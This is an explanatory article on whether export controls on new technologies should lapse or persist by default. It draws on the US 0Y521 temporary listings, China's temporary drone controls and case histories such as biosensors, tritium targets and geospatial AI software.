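# Should controls on emerging technologies expire or persist by default?

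## What happens to a control when nobody acts

Governments restrict technologies that could do serious harm if misused. Some restrictions ban an activity outright, but more often they require a company to get a licence before it sells, exports or builds something. Most restrictions rely on a control list, an official list of goods, software, technology or activities that are banned or need permission. Every control has a default, which is what happens to it if nobody acts. Under default expiry, a control ends on a set date unless a body acts to renew or replace it. Lawyers often call a provision that sets such a date a sunset clause. Under default persistence, a control stays in force until a body acts to remove or change it, and a listing that works this way is called indefinite.

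The default decides what happens to a control only when officials fail to act, so its importance depends on how often they fail. If they reviewed every control on time and judged each one well, they would end up with the same list of controls under either default. Export controls are a good place to look because some expire by default and others persist, sometimes within one set of rules.

### Control lists and the people who change them

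In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs the Export Administration Regulations. These mainly cover dual-use items, which are civilian products with military uses, such as powerful computers and infrared cameras. The State Department keeps a separate list for weapons. Each entry on the Commerce list has an Export Control Classification Number (ECCN), which tells exporters which rules apply. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2012) put the number of entries at about 500. Items that fall under the regulations but match no entry are called "EAR99", and exporters can ship most of them without a licence. Ordinary entries last indefinitely. The most relevant exception is the 0Y521 series, a group of five codes for temporary listings that lapse unless BIS extends or replaces them.

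Most controlled items come from export control lists that governments agree on in four groups, known as multilateral regimes. The Nuclear Suppliers Group dates from 1975, the Australia Group (chemical and biological weapons) from 1985, the Missile Technology Control Regime from 1987 and the Wassenaar Arrangement (conventional arms and dual-use goods) from 1996. SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, describes them as informal groups that work by consensus. None of them can license or block a shipment. Members write the lists into their own law and decide on licences themselves.

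Only a state can propose a change to an item's entry on a control list. *Revising export control lists* (Evans 2014), a study for the Flemish Peace Institute, found that proposals to add an item come mostly from governments, often from defence ministries. Proposals to remove one often start with companies whose products need licences that foreign competitors don't need. Those companies then have to persuade a government to propose the removal.

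Often nothing happens, partly because few people are available to do the work. The BIS unit that writes rules and handles licence applications had 218 employees in a March 2024 budget request, and nearly a fifth of them had since left, according to *AI Chip Export Drive Stalls Inside Commerce Department*, a Bloomberg article that TTNews carried in 2026. The bureau's budget rose 23% for 2026, but most of the new money was for enforcement posts. The problem is not new. In 1979 GAO, the auditing arm of Congress, found that low priority and some agencies' inability to prepare complete technical positions had held back American proposals for revising the list of CoCom, the Western export control committee of the Cold War.

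Agendas are crowded too. Wassenaar members deal with roughly 60 proposed additions, deletions and changes in a typical year, according to Evans, and give final approval at a two-day plenary where they must also settle the budget. A change takes at least a year to go from proposal to national law, and often much longer.

Under consensus, a single member can also veto a change, and Evans reports that several states have blocked every change in a given year to make a wider political point. Russia, a member of three of the four regimes, has been vetoing new entries. SIPRI's *Dual-use and arms trade controls*, a chapter of its 2026 yearbook, describes how a growing number of states and the EU responded in 2025 by adopting the blocked controls on their own. Drafters should expect this kind of deliberate inaction, because a member that likes the default outcome can secure it by refusing to agree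 to anything else.

### One item under each default

In this invented example, a government lists a handheld scanner that identifies the contents of a sealed container from fifty metres away. It does so at the start of year 1 because a hostile army would like to have the scanner and only two firms in the world, both domestic, can make it. At the end of year 3, a foreign firm begins selling an equally good scanner to anyone who can pay, and from then on the control protects nothing. The responsible office never reviews the listing.

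| Year | Does the reason for the control still hold? | Default expiry, one-year term | Default persistence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | In force | In force |
| 2 | Yes | Ended: accidental lapse | In force |
| 3 | Yes | Ended: accidental lapse | In force |
| 4 | No | Ended | In force: stale control |
| 5 | No | Ended | In force: stale control |

A control's term is how long it runs before somebody must renew it. If the term is one year and nobody renews the control, the army can buy scanners throughout years 2 and 3. This is an accidental lapse, in which a control that is still warranted ends because the responsible body failed to act in time. If the control persists by default, it serves its purpose for three years and then becomes a stale control, one still in force after the reason for it has gone. The domestic firms lose sales to their foreign rival in years 4 and 5, and would still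 be losing them in year 10.

Each default gives the wrong result for two of the five years here, but only because of the dates chosen. The defaults differ more in the work needed to avoid the error. Under default expiry, the office would have had to renew the listing at the end of years 1 and 2, after which doing nothing gives the right result. Under default persistence, it would have had to act only once, at the end of year 3, but without a scheduled date to prompt it. A three-year term would have given the right result with no further work, but nobody could have known that in year 1.

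Real stale controls look a lot like years 4 and 5. Reinsch (2008), who ran American dual-use controls under President Clinton and later headed an exporters' association, gave a Senate subcommittee the example of computers, whose licensing rules relied on an outdated measure of computing power. George W. Bush promised during the 2000 campaign to change the measure, but the change took more than five years because the agencies disagreed. Exporters could still get licences in the meantime, but licensing delayed many computers for no good reason. Stale controls may also weaken security. The American Security Project, in *US Export Controls* (2010), reported a worry that officials handling large numbers of routine applications would miss the few that mattered.

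The closest American case to an accidental lapse of controls involves the Export Administration Act, the statute behind export controls, which Congress had to renew periodically. It expired in March 1984, and a bill to renew it then failed in negotiations between the House and the Senate, as the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, recounted soon afterwards. It expired again in August 2001, when the last of several short extensions ended, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Initiative* (2017). Congress missed the deadline both times, but the controls survived because the president continued them under a separate emergency powers law.

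### The one-way ratchet

Control lists tend to gain items more easily than they lose them, a pattern known as the one-way ratchet. The usual explanation is that officials want to avoid blame. If an official removes an item and an adversary then uses it, critics can point to the decision and the person who made it. If the official keeps a needless listing, the cost is scattered lost sales that few people outside the affected firms notice, so a cautious official keeps the item listed. The regimes' rules also favor additions, since members generally accept that a state may control items at home beyond those on the common lists but may not drop any that are on them.

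There is reasonably good evidence that controls tend to stay in place when nobody acts. When the Nuclear Suppliers Group reviewed its lists between 2010 and 2013, members made about 120 proposals, and Evans found that only a few were for deletions. Members reasoned that the lists should stay "non-proliferation proof" and that licensing officers could take commercial interests into account later. Reinsch, who was speaking for exporters but had also run the American control system, told senators that periodic reviews of the country's dual-use list had been "frequently promised, occasionally begun, and never completed", and that the list was growing when it should have been shrinking.

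The evidence for this explanation is more anecdotal. Officials do take blame for loosening controls. *More than F-16 Bolts*, by the American watchdog group POGO, attacked an administration for moving military items to a less strict list. In July 2026 Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, criticised BIS for suspending and rescinding rules and for reportedly refusing to blacklist more than 100 companies. She also complained about slow licensing, but not about needless entries. Exporters complain about needless entries loudly and often, but their complaints are probably easier to discount because they have a commercial interest.

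Control lists do sometimes shrink. CoCom made large cuts in 1954, 1958 and 1990, and the National Academies' *Finding Common Ground* (1991) cited the 1990 cuts as proof of the value of strong presidential leadership. Smaller removals happen without such leadership. The Wassenaar Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes* (2025) records the removal of certain temperature sensors and underwater vision systems that members no longer thought had military significance.

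Critics of the ratchet have often proposed default expiry to fix it. *Beyond "Fortress America"* (2009), a report by a National Academies committee, recommended that every item the United States controls on its own come off the list each year unless officials could justify keeping it. The head of a new coordinating centre could also order an item's removal whenever an agency missed its review deadline. Reinsch (2009), in *NFTC President's Speech at "The Coping with U.S. Export Controls" Conference*, proposed much the same idea on behalf of industry, calling it "default to decontrol". Both proposals treat outdated controls as the main danger, which is reasonable for a long list full of ageing products but less clearly so for a technology that has only just appeared.

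### Why new technologies are the hard case

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), the British scholar David Collingridge gave the standard account of why it is hard to control something new, a problem he called the "dilemma of control". Early in a technology's life, a government can steer it fairly cheaply but does not know what harm it will do. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article, explains that early designs keep changing, and their effects show only once people have built them into products and used them at scale. By then, other technologies and whole industries depend on the technology, so changing it means changing them too. Collingridge wrote, "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen" (quoted in Edge's *What Is Your Favorite Deep, Elegant, or Beautiful Explanation?*, 2012). Once the need is plain, he added, change has become slow and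 expensive.

People can cite this dilemma for either default. Supporters of default expiry will argue that officials who list a technology in its first year are guessing, that many of their guesses will be wrong, and that an end date forces them to look again when more is known. Those who favor default persistence will reply that the first years may be the only time when control is feasible. If a listing lapses in year 2, they will say, a government that wants it back in year 4 will face an established industry, foreign customers and copies it cannot recall.

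Collingridge's remedy was to prefer decisions that people can later reverse and correct, rather than rely on better forecasts. Which default this favours depends on which mistake would be harder to undo for the particular technology, and on how soon anyone will know enough to tell. A listing with an end date is easy to undo, which favours expiry. But letting a technology spread is also a decision, and often the less reversible one. A government can delete a national listing with a short notice, but it cannot retrieve a design file that has left the country. The case for persistence is much weaker if foreign firms are about to produce the same thing, because the control would then delay the spread only slightly, and the domestic firms that lost their market might not recover it.

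### What a drafter has to choose

A control with no end date persists by default, even if its drafter never considered the question. A drafter who chooses expiry must also decide how long the control lasts before it needs renewal. Too short a term uses up scarce staff time on renewals and makes accidental lapses more likely, while too long a term leaves outdated controls in place almost as surely as an indefinite listing would. The drafter must also specify who has to agree to a renewal, and by what majority. Members of consensus bodies readily use their vetoes, so requiring everyone's agreement can make expiry almost certain.

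The remaining choice is what replaces the control when it ends. An item whose temporary US listing runs out goes back to EAR99, so inaction there means freer trade. Inaction can also tighten controls, as in a case from the US–China trade deal that Egan, Fisch and colleagues (2025) describe in *BIS Suspends Affiliates Rule for One Year*. BIS had extended its export restrictions to certain foreign companies owned by blacklisted firms, and in November 2025 it suspended that rule for a year. Because the end date applied to the suspension, the stricter rule would return automatically on November 10, 2026 unless BIS took further action.

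## How a listing that expires by default works

The American rules for temporary listings cover all of these choices in a few paragraphs. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) proposed the 0Y521 series in July 2011 and adopted it with some changes, effective April 13, 2012. The "Y" stands for any letter from A to E, depending on whether the item is a product, production equipment, a material, software or technology. BIS called the new series "an empty box to be filled" because the rule created the codes without listing anything under them. BIS added the first items, biosensors, in 2013. The current text is almost the same as the 2012 version and appears in paragraph (a)(8) of *§ 742.6 Regional stability* in the eCFR, the government's online edition of its regulations.

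### From finding to listing

To list an item, Commerce must first determine, with the agreement of Defense and State, that it should need an export licence, either because it gives the United States "at least a significant military or intelligence advantage" or for foreign policy reasons. The item must also not appear elsewhere on the Commerce list.

One company that commented on the draft found the word "advantage" too subjective. BIS accepted that the word needs some interpretation but kept it because it wanted a fairly high threshold. Another company asked BIS to drop foreign policy as a ground, and BIS refused. The high threshold applies only when the departments rely on military or intelligence advantage, since the text sets no minimum for foreign policy reasons. Any one of the three departments can stop a listing, which is probably the stronger safeguard.

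BIS then publishes the listing as a final rule, without proposing it first. It argued that advance notice would harm national security, presumably because exporters could ship the item before the licence requirement began. It also declined to consult the affected companies privately, since that would be unfair to everyone else. Industry has some say through BIS's technical advisory committees, which review the drafts.

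The control and its one-year clock both start on the day of publication. From that day, exporters can consult a public BIS table that gives the item's description, its listing date and the date on which it will become EAR99 if nothing else happens. Exporters have no duty to ask whether a new product should be in the series until BIS publishes a listing.

### What a listing requires

A 0Y521 item now needs a licence for every destination except Canada, Australia and the United Kingdom. In 2012 the only exception was Canada, and people still often describe the series that way. These items fall under the "regional stability column 1" controls, which the Bureau of Industry and Security lifted for Australia and the United Kingdom in April 2024, as its *Export Control Revisions for Australia, United Kingdom, United States (AUKUS) Enhanced Trilateral* (2024) explains. Some items, mostly firearms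 and related goods, still need a licence for those two countries, but the corrected list of them in the Federal Register's *Export Control Revisions for Australia* (2024) includes no 0Y521 code.

Licence exceptions, which let exporters ship certain items without applying for a licence, are mostly unavailable. The only one that covers every 0Y521 item, GOV, is for official use by US government personnel and agencies. BIS can add exceptions for a particular item if Defense and State agree. Otherwise the exporter must apply for a licence, and officials decide case by case whether the shipment could strengthen a country's military in a way that upsets the regional balance, contrary to American foreign policy interests. A listing therefore doesn't ban exports, and BIS told commenters it would have discretion to approve many of them.

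Exporters cannot challenge a listing through the ordinary appeals process. BIS reasoned that a listing depends on a judgment about military advantage or foreign policy, whereas an ordinary classification depends on an item's technical characteristics. Anyone may still ask BIS to amend or revoke the regulation, but BIS suggested that the public might do better to comment on the item's permanent classification, partly because the temporary one would probably not last long.

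That is a reasonable defence of a one-year listing, though it gets weaker with each extension. Companies get no notice, no chance to comment beforehand and no appeal, but they can expect the control to end soon unless the government finds a better basis for it.

### The clock and the three exits

The first term is one year. BIS may extend it twice, for a year each time, if the US government has submitted a proposal to the relevant multilateral regime for common controls on the item. After three years, BIS can extend the listing only if the Under Secretary for Industry and Security, who heads the bureau, determines that doing so is in the country's national security or foreign policy interests. BIS must publish every extension.

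At each deadline, a listing can lead to a permanent code, an extension or EAR99. Officials have to work through these questions:

1. Does the item still need a control? If not, BIS can let the listing run out, and the item becomes EAR99.
2. If it does, have the departments agreed on a lasting classification? If so, BIS publishes a rule that gives the item an ordinary ECCN, and the temporary listing ends.
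3. If they have not, and the listing is in its first or second year, has the government submitted a proposal to a regime? If so, BIS may extend the listing by a year.
4. If the listing has already run for three years, has the Under Secretary made the required determination? If so, BIS may extend it again.
5. Has BIS published a new code or an extension by the deadline? If not, the item becomes EAR99, even if every official involved wanted to keep the control.

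The second step changes the default from expiry to persistence, so a temporary listing can lead to an indefinite one. BIS intended this, describing the series as a way to impose a licence requirement quickly while the government worked out what lasting control, if any, the item should have.

The third step requires the government to have submitted a proposal, but the regime need not have accepted it. BIS can still extend the listing even if a member of the Wassenaar Arrangement vetoes the proposal. The requirement works mainly as a deadline for American officials, who must draft a proposal within the first year or lose the option of extending. The requirement also makes at least one extension likely for any item headed for common controls, because the regimes change their lists slowly.

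The fourth step was added late. The 2011 draft capped a listing at three years, which some commenters thought was too long. BIS replied that a shorter period would not give the regimes enough time. It then decided that even three years might be too short "on rare occasions" and removed the cap. The final text does not limit how many further extensions the Under Secretary can approve, or require Defense and State to agree to them, although both had to agree to the original listing. A listing still expires by default, because someone must act and publish a notice for each extension, but a determined bureau could keep it going for many years.

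For the hypothetical scanner described earlier, how long the control lasts depends largely on whether the government submits a proposal. If it submits one during year 1, two extensions carry the control to the end of year 3, when the foreign competitor appears. To keep it longer, the Under Secretary would have to justify a control that no longer protects anything. If nobody submits a proposal and the departments don't agree on a permanent code, the control ends after year 1, two years too early.

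### The munitions category behind the series

BIS modelled the series on Category XXI of the US Munitions List, the State Department's weapons list. This category, titled "Miscellaneous Articles", gives the department a place for military items that no other category describes. BIS had a similar need for new dual-use products, which could fall outside the Commerce list however dangerous they were.

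BIS called the new series equivalent to Category XXI, but with a limitation. While an item is in a 0Y521 code, the government has to seek multilateral controls, find a longer-term classification or decide that the item needs no control. The main difference is that a 0Y521 listing expires by default, while Category XXI sets no date by which an article must move elsewhere or drop off the list.

Some commenters feared that the series would have the same faults as Category XXI, which they called "vague and worrisome". BIS responded by pointing to the published descriptions and stated time limits. The time limits address only part of the complaint, because exporters still cannot predict which unlisted product BIS will pick next.

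The two also cover different kinds of goods. When a commenter asked for the same licence exemptions that the munitions rules allow, BIS replied that no parallel was necessary because 0Y521 items would not be defence articles moved from the State Department's list. If the review shows that a 0Y521 item is military, however, the government can move it to Category XXI or another munitions category, and the expiry date then no longer applies.

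### China's temporary controls

China also has temporary controls with a fixed term, but it bases renewal on an internal review. China Daily's *Export Control Law of the People's Republic of China* (2020) gives the original rule in English. Article 9 lets the export control authorities impose a temporary control on goods, technologies or services that are not on the control list, with approval from the State Council (China's cabinet) or from both it and the Central Military Commission. The term cannot exceed two years. Before it ends, the authorities must assess the control and decide whether to end it, extend it or add the item to the list. Article 9 set no limit on the number of extensions.

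A Chinese regulation on dual-use items added a limit on extending temporary controls from December 1, 2024. Under Article 12, as translated in *Regulation of the People's Republic of China on Export Controls for Dual-Use* (2026) by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the Ministry of Commerce must cancel a control that is no longer needed and list an item that needs long-term control. Extension is for items that still need control but do not belong on the list. A temporary control "shall not be extended more than twice", and each period "shall not exceed two years each time", so it can last six years at most.

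Article 12 does not state what happens if the ministry misses its review. Its two-year maximum implies the control ends, but the American rule is clearer because it specifies the date and the category the item then falls into. Article 12 also does not state whether the ministry could let a control end and then impose a new one on the same item, which would be an easy way around the six-year limit.

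### The drone case

On July 31, 2023, the ministry and three other bodies issued two notices on drones with different defaults. Announcement 27 put ordinary controls, with no end date, on parts and related equipment such as engines, infrared imaging devices and anti-drone jammers. Announcement 28 put a temporary control on certain complete drones. According to the Hong Kong Trade and Industry Department's *Commercial Information Circular No. 539/2023* (2023), the temporary control started on September 1, 2023, and was to last no more than two years.

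CISTEC, a Japanese export control centre, translated both notices in *中国商務部によるドローン及びその関連品目の輸出規制について* (2023) and identified Announcement 28 as the first temporary control under the 2020 law. It covered drones that a pilot could fly beyond natural sight for more than 30 minutes, and that weighed more than 7 kg at take-off or 4 kg empty. A drone also had to have at least one of six features, such as a device for dropping objects or a sensitive infrared camera. China had controlled more capable drones since 2015 on terms similar to those of the multilateral regimes, so the new control went further than the regimes' members had agreed. CISTEC put the control in the context of Western complaints about Chinese drones reaching Russia for use in Ukraine.

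Announcement 28 also had a broader provision, which lasted as long as the temporary control. Nobody could export any other drone, including small consumer drones that needed no licence, if they knew or should have known that the buyer would use it for weapons of mass destruction, terrorism or military purposes.

A year later, the ministry replaced these rules with Announcement 31 of 2024. The announcement lifted the temporary control on consumer-grade drones from September 1, 2024, according to Xinhua's *China's commerce ministry adjusts UAV export controls* (2024). It also revised the standards for some parts and added high-precision inertial measurement equipment, which tracks a drone's movement. Global Trade Alert's *China*, an entry in a database of trade measures, records the temporary control's last day as August 31, 2024. The control had run for half its maximum term.

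The text in WorldECR's *China imposes new export controls on ‘dual-use’ parts for military and civilian* (2024) repeats the end-use ban for all drones outside the lists and gives no end date. The ministry had therefore dropped the licence requirement for drones of a certain weight and equipment, but kept the controls on parts and made the end-use ban permanent. It may have concluded that the ban burdened ordinary exporters much less than licensing did, though neither notice gives that as a reason.

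Announcement 31 lasted as a separate document only until December 1, 2024. CISTEC's *2024年12月1日より廃止の公告* (2024) translates an official list of eleven notices, including Announcement 31, that ceased to apply that day. China's first unified list of dual-use items took effect the same day, according to *2024年の処罰事例を中心とした輸出管理法の運用動向のアップデート* (2025) from JETRO, Japan's trade promotion agency. The repeal was therefore mostly a consolidation. Global Trade Alert gives no end date for the control on inertial equipment. The end-use ban is less certain to have carried over in the same form, because it applied to drones that were on no list.

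The repealed notices also included two older controls that the government had called temporary. One, from 2003, covered tributyl phosphate, a solvent used in nuclear fuel reprocessing, and stayed in force for about 21 years. The other, from 2015, covered certain long-range and spraying drones, had no end date, and stayed in force for about nine years. Both remained for four years after the new law set a two-year maximum for temporary controls. Calling a control temporary evidently does little to end it unless the text also gives an end date.

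The 2023 control did have a date, and officials decided to end it early. This is some evidence that the ministry takes its reviews seriously, but it is only one case. It also cannot show what would have happened if nobody had looked at the control before September 2025.

### How the two systems differ

| | US 0Y521 series | Chinese temporary controls |
|---|---|---|
| Who must agree at the start | Commerce, Defense and State | Ministry of Commerce, with approval from the State Council, or from it and the Central Military Commission |
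| Term | One year | Up to two years |
| Renewal test | Years 2 and 3: a proposal submitted to a regime. Later: the Under Secretary's determination | A review finds that control is still necessary but that listing is not appropriate |
| Number of renewals | Two on the first test, then no fixed limit | Two |
| Link to other states' controls | Required for the first two renewals | None required for renewal |
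| If nobody acts | Item becomes EAR99 | Not stated, though the maximum term implies that the control ends |

The American test for the first two renewals is easy to check because it depends on whether the government has submitted a proposal. But officials can meet it without reviewing the item again, so it is a weak test of whether the control is still worth having. The Chinese test is more relevant because it depends on whether the control is still needed, but the ministry reviews its own control and Article 12 does not require it to publish its reasons.

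Requiring a government to propose its control to a multilateral regime matters most when foreign firms can make the same technology, because it pushes the government to seek matching controls from other states. China can renew a control without asking other states to adopt it. This suits a country that dominates production, as China does in consumer drones. It would also suit the United States in the rare case of a technology that only American firms can supply.

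China's limit on renewals restricts only the temporary form of the control, so it is less strict than it looks. After six years, the ministry has to choose between ending the control and listing the item permanently. If controls are harder to remove than to add in China too, the ministry will usually list the item. The American rules don't force that choice, because undecided officials can extend the control for another year, but this also lets them put off the decision indefinitely.

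## What became of the items given temporary US listings

BIS has used the 0Y521 series at least six times, starting with biosensors in 2013. Five items were listed before the 2020 listing of AI software for analysing satellite and aerial images, which people often describe as the first use. No listing appears to have run for more than three years.

| Item | Start | Extensions | Regime approached | Outcome | Time taken |
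|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biosensors | March 28, 2013 | None | Australia Group, which declined | Lapsed on March 28, 2014 | 12 months |
| Fly-by-wire source code and technology | June 20, 2013 | One, 45 days after the end date | Wassenaar Arrangement, which agreed in December 2014 | Indefinite listing from May 21, 2015 | 23 months |
| Wing-folding software and technology | July 1, 2014 | None needed | Wassenaar Arrangement, which agreed in December 2014 | Indefinite listing from May 21, 2015 | Nearly 11 months |
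| Epoxy that hides components from X-rays | November 16, 2015 | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown; first end date was November 16, 2016 | Unknown |
| Tritium targets and technology | August 8, 2016 | None mentioned when BIS made the control indefinite | Nuclear Suppliers Group, which agreed in June 2017 | Indefinite listing from April 5, 2018 | 20 months |
| Geospatial AI software | January 6, 2020 | Two | Wassenaar Arrangement; no known agreement | Probably lapsed on January 6, 2023 | 36 months |

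### Biosensors and an epoxy

The biosensor listing was narrow. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Amendment to the Export Administration Regulations* (2013), it covered only systems that could detect six airborne agents, including anthrax, ricin and the plague bacterium. A system also had to show results in three minutes or less, both collect and identify particles, contain antibodies for at least one of the agents, and use bioluminescence, which is light from a biochemical reaction. The listing included related software and technology but excluded systems that detect germs in food.

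The US government proposed matching controls on the biosensors to the Australia Group, which decided not to adopt them. American officials did not ask again, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Technical Amendments to the Export Administration Regulations* (2014), and BIS neither extended the temporary listing nor gave the biosensors an ordinary code. They became EAR99 items on March 28, 2014.

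The government had submitted a proposal, so it could have kept the control for another year. It let the control expire, which looks like a decision rather than an accident. This is also close to what the designers of the series had in mind. The government acted quickly, failed to persuade its partners, and dropped the control without having to agree on a rule to remove it. It is harder to judge whether that was the right result. Three departments had found a year earlier that the biosensors warranted control, and the Australia Group's refusal did not change what the biosensors could do. But the refusal left other members free to export similar systems, which would have made an American control less useful if their companies could build them.

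BIS received two comments on the listing. One commenter warned that it might restrict biosensors more tightly than the munitions rules would, with "chilling effects toward academic research". The other thought the technology entry might be too broad. BIS replied to both in August 2014, four months after the control ended, saying that the lapse had made their comments moot. A one-year control can easily end before the agency answers objections to it, which matters more when the agency has skipped consultation beforehand.

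What happened to the epoxy is much less clear. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Amendment to the Export Administration Regulations to Add XBS Epoxy System* (2015) describes a material that hides critical components from X-ray and terahertz imaging, presumably to stop others from copying them. If BIS neither extended the listing nor moved the epoxy to an ordinary classification code, it became EAR99 on November 16, 2016. The entry is also unusual in naming what looks like a single product, so a rival's epoxy that did the same job might not have been covered.

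### Aircraft controls that Wassenaar adopted

In a fly-by-wire aircraft, computers read the pilot's controls and send electrical signals to move the flaps and rudder. Source code for developing these systems needed an export licence before 2013. In December 2012, Wassenaar members agreed to remove an overlap between two sets of controls on flight-control technology. Officials then discovered that the change had also removed controls on some source code and technology that the remaining set did not cover. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2012 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2013) put these items into the 0Y521 series while the government asked Wassenaar to control them again.

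The series was meant for items that no entry yet described, but BIS unexpectedly used it here to repair an indefinite control that had lost part of its coverage, apparently through a drafting mistake. The change barely affected exporters' paperwork, since they could keep their existing licences. The episode also shows that a control can lose coverage through careless editing even when it persists by default.

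Replacing the control text took almost two years. Wassenaar members had not agreed on new text by the summer of 2014, so the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) extended the listing to June 20, 2015, explaining in its *Wassenaar Arrangement 2013 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2014) that negotiations were continuing. Members agreed that December, and the new controls took effect in the United States on May 21, 2015, through BIS's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2014 Plenary Agreements Implementation and Country Policy Amendments* (2015). By then the negotiators had worked out more precisely which technology mattered. One new entry, for example, covers technology for designing a fault-tolerant system whose probability of losing control is below one in a billion.

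Wing-folding systems came to the series from the State Department's weapons list. Officials reviewed the software and technology for developing them and concluded that they gave the United States a significant military advantage, but not the "critical" one that would justify munitions controls. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revisions to the Export Administration Regulations (EAR)* (2014) therefore moved them to the Commerce list, under 0Y521 codes, while the government sought a Wassenaar control. BIS had told a commenter in 2012 that the series would not hold items from the weapons list, but two years later it used the series for these. In this case, the temporary listing loosened controls while keeping some in place during the move.

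Wassenaar members agreed to the wing-folding control in December 2014, five months after the listing began. They limited it to large, high-speed civil jets because folding wings had until then mostly been used on aircraft-carrier planes and smaller civil aircraft. BIS gave the software and technology ordinary codes in the same May 2015 rule, so this listing needed no extension. It is the only one of the six listings known to have led to an indefinite control within its first year.

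### Tritium targets

Tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen used in nuclear weapons, can be made by putting a target containing lithium into the core of a reactor. BIS listed these targets and the technology for developing and producing them in August 2016, in the Federal Register rule *Amendment to the Export Administration Regulations To Add Targets* (2016). The Energy Department agreed to the listing, along with the usual three departments.

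The US government submitted a proposal to the Nuclear Suppliers Group within the first year, as the rules require for an extension, and the group adopted it in June 2017. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Reclassification of Targets for the Production of Tritium* (2018) added the agreed control to US regulations only in April 2018.

The lasting control covers only targets with lithium enriched in the isotope lithium-6, whereas the temporary one covered targets with any lithium. It also adds components designed for the targets, such as lithium pellets and specially coated cladding. Nobody had commented on the temporary listing, so the changes came from within government or from negotiations with other states.

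### Two missed dates

The fly-by-wire and tritium controls may both have lapsed before they became indefinite. The published end date for the fly-by-wire listing was June 20, 2014, but the rule extending it took effect 45 days later, on August 4. The tritium listing was due to end on August 8, 2017, but the ordinary code took effect 240 days later, and the 2018 rule mentions no extension. Unless BIS published another notice in time, the items were EAR99 during those periods.

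The rules on this point are strict, and BIS has interpreted them strictly. On August 4, 2014, the day it extended the fly-by-wire listing, BIS published a separate rule stating that the biosensors had "automatically" become EAR99 when their end date passed. By the same reasoning, the fly-by-wire items had become EAR99 in June. But BIS called its action an extension and justified it by the Wassenaar negotiations, without explaining what had applied since June 20. BIS also wrote the 2018 rule as if the tritium control had never stopped, saying that the rule would help "continue to prevent exports" to dangerous users.

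BIS has treated even short gaps as a risk. When it listed the tritium targets in 2016, it waived the usual 30-day wait before a rule takes effect, arguing that the delay would give exporters a chance to ship to dangerous users. A 240-day gap would have given them eight times as long. The targets would still have been partly controlled, because separate rules restrict exports of any item for nuclear weapons work. The fly-by-wire gap was shorter but perhaps harder to repair, because a company can send source code abroad in minutes and BIS cannot get it back. It is unknown whether anyone took advantage of either gap, though many exporters probably assumed that the controls were still in force.

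Both delays seem to have been accidental lapses rather than the result of doubts about the controls. In the tritium case, other states had already agreed to the control by June 2017, and BIS still had weeks to publish an extension. The fly-by-wire extension came out in a long rule that also changed controls on lasers, computers and dozens of other items. BIS could have extended the listing with a short notice in June, but seems to have waited for the larger rule. Both lapses happened when the series held only a few items, each with its end date in a public table, so a larger set of expiring controls would probably produce more of them.

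The one-year term contributed to the problem. The three listings that became indefinite did so after about 11, 20 and 23 months, so two of them needed an extension even though other states eventually agreed to the controls. BIS could predict that need fairly early, because Wassenaar approves changes only at its December plenary. After the 2014 plenary, writing the approved changes into US rules took more than five months.

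### The geospatial AI software

The AI listing began on January 6, 2020. It covered software for training a deep convolutional neural network, a type of machine-learning model widely used to recognise images, to analyse geospatial imagery and point clouds. A point cloud is a set of data points with coordinates, which together can describe the shape of a surface. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Software Specially Designed To Automate the Analysis of Geospatial Imagery* (2020), software needed a licence only if it did all of the following:

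1. It gave the user a graphical interface for identifying objects, such as vehicles or houses, in the imagery and point clouds. The user could then extract positive samples, which show the object of interest, and negative samples, which do not.
2. It reduced the variation between pixels in the positive samples by standardising their scale, colour and rotation.
3. It trained the neural network to detect the object from the positive and negative samples.
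4. It used the trained network to identify objects in geospatial imagery, by matching the rotational pattern in the positive samples with that of objects in the imagery.

An analyst might use such a program to mark a missile launcher in a few dozen satellite images, along with some lorries that resemble it. The program would rotate and resize the launcher images to a common standard, train the network on them, and then search images of a whole region for more launchers. The same program could help a city count houses or an insurer find damaged roofs. The rule only restates the general grounds for a listing and does not describe any particular military use.

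Requiring all four features exempted most image-recognition software from the control, which limited the burden on civilian developers. But it also made the control easy to avoid. A developer could replace the graphical interface with typed commands, or prepare the samples without standardising their rotation, and the program would no longer match the description. Software changes quickly, so a definition based on the features of one program can go out of date well before the listing ends.

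The geospatial listing was also limited to the software itself. It did not include the related technology, meaning the know-how for developing or producing the item, which BIS listed for biosensors, fly-by-wire systems, folding wings and tritium targets. An engineer could therefore have explained to a foreign company how to build a similar program without needing a licence under this entry. The entry also did not separately cover trained networks, which a foreign military might find more useful than the training software.

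BIS invited comments until March 6, 2020, and announced that the government planned to propose a common control to Wassenaar. The pandemic then prevented some of the meetings at which Wassenaar members could have considered it. BIS extended the listing in January 2021 and again in January 2022, which moved the end date to January 6, 2023 and used up both ordinary extensions. The three-year allowance was meant to give slow regimes time to act, on the assumption that they would be meeting. By the end of 2022, Russia's vetoes had made agreement on a new Wassenaar entry even less likely.

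Any further extension would have needed the Under Secretary's determination. In June 2026, the published table still showed January 6, 2023 as the end date. This is good evidence that BIS never extended the listing again, because an extension would have changed the date. It is weaker evidence that BIS never moved the software to an ordinary code, since BIS has sometimes left an old entry in place after moving an item. Still, the software most likely became EAR99 in January 2023.

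If so, the first AI software in the series spent three years under American control without other states agreeing to match it. The control may still have been useful, because officials could review exports during those years. Its lapse then spared them from maintaining a definition that developers could avoid. Judging whether the benefit was worth the cost would require knowing how many companies applied for licences and how many sales they lost, and the listing rule includes no estimate of either.

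### Entries that outlived their controls

The text of an expired listing stays in the regulations until BIS publishes a rule to delete it. The biosensor entries stayed for about four months after the control lapsed. BIS removed them in August 2014, explaining that they imposed no licence requirement but could confuse readers about the biosensors' status.

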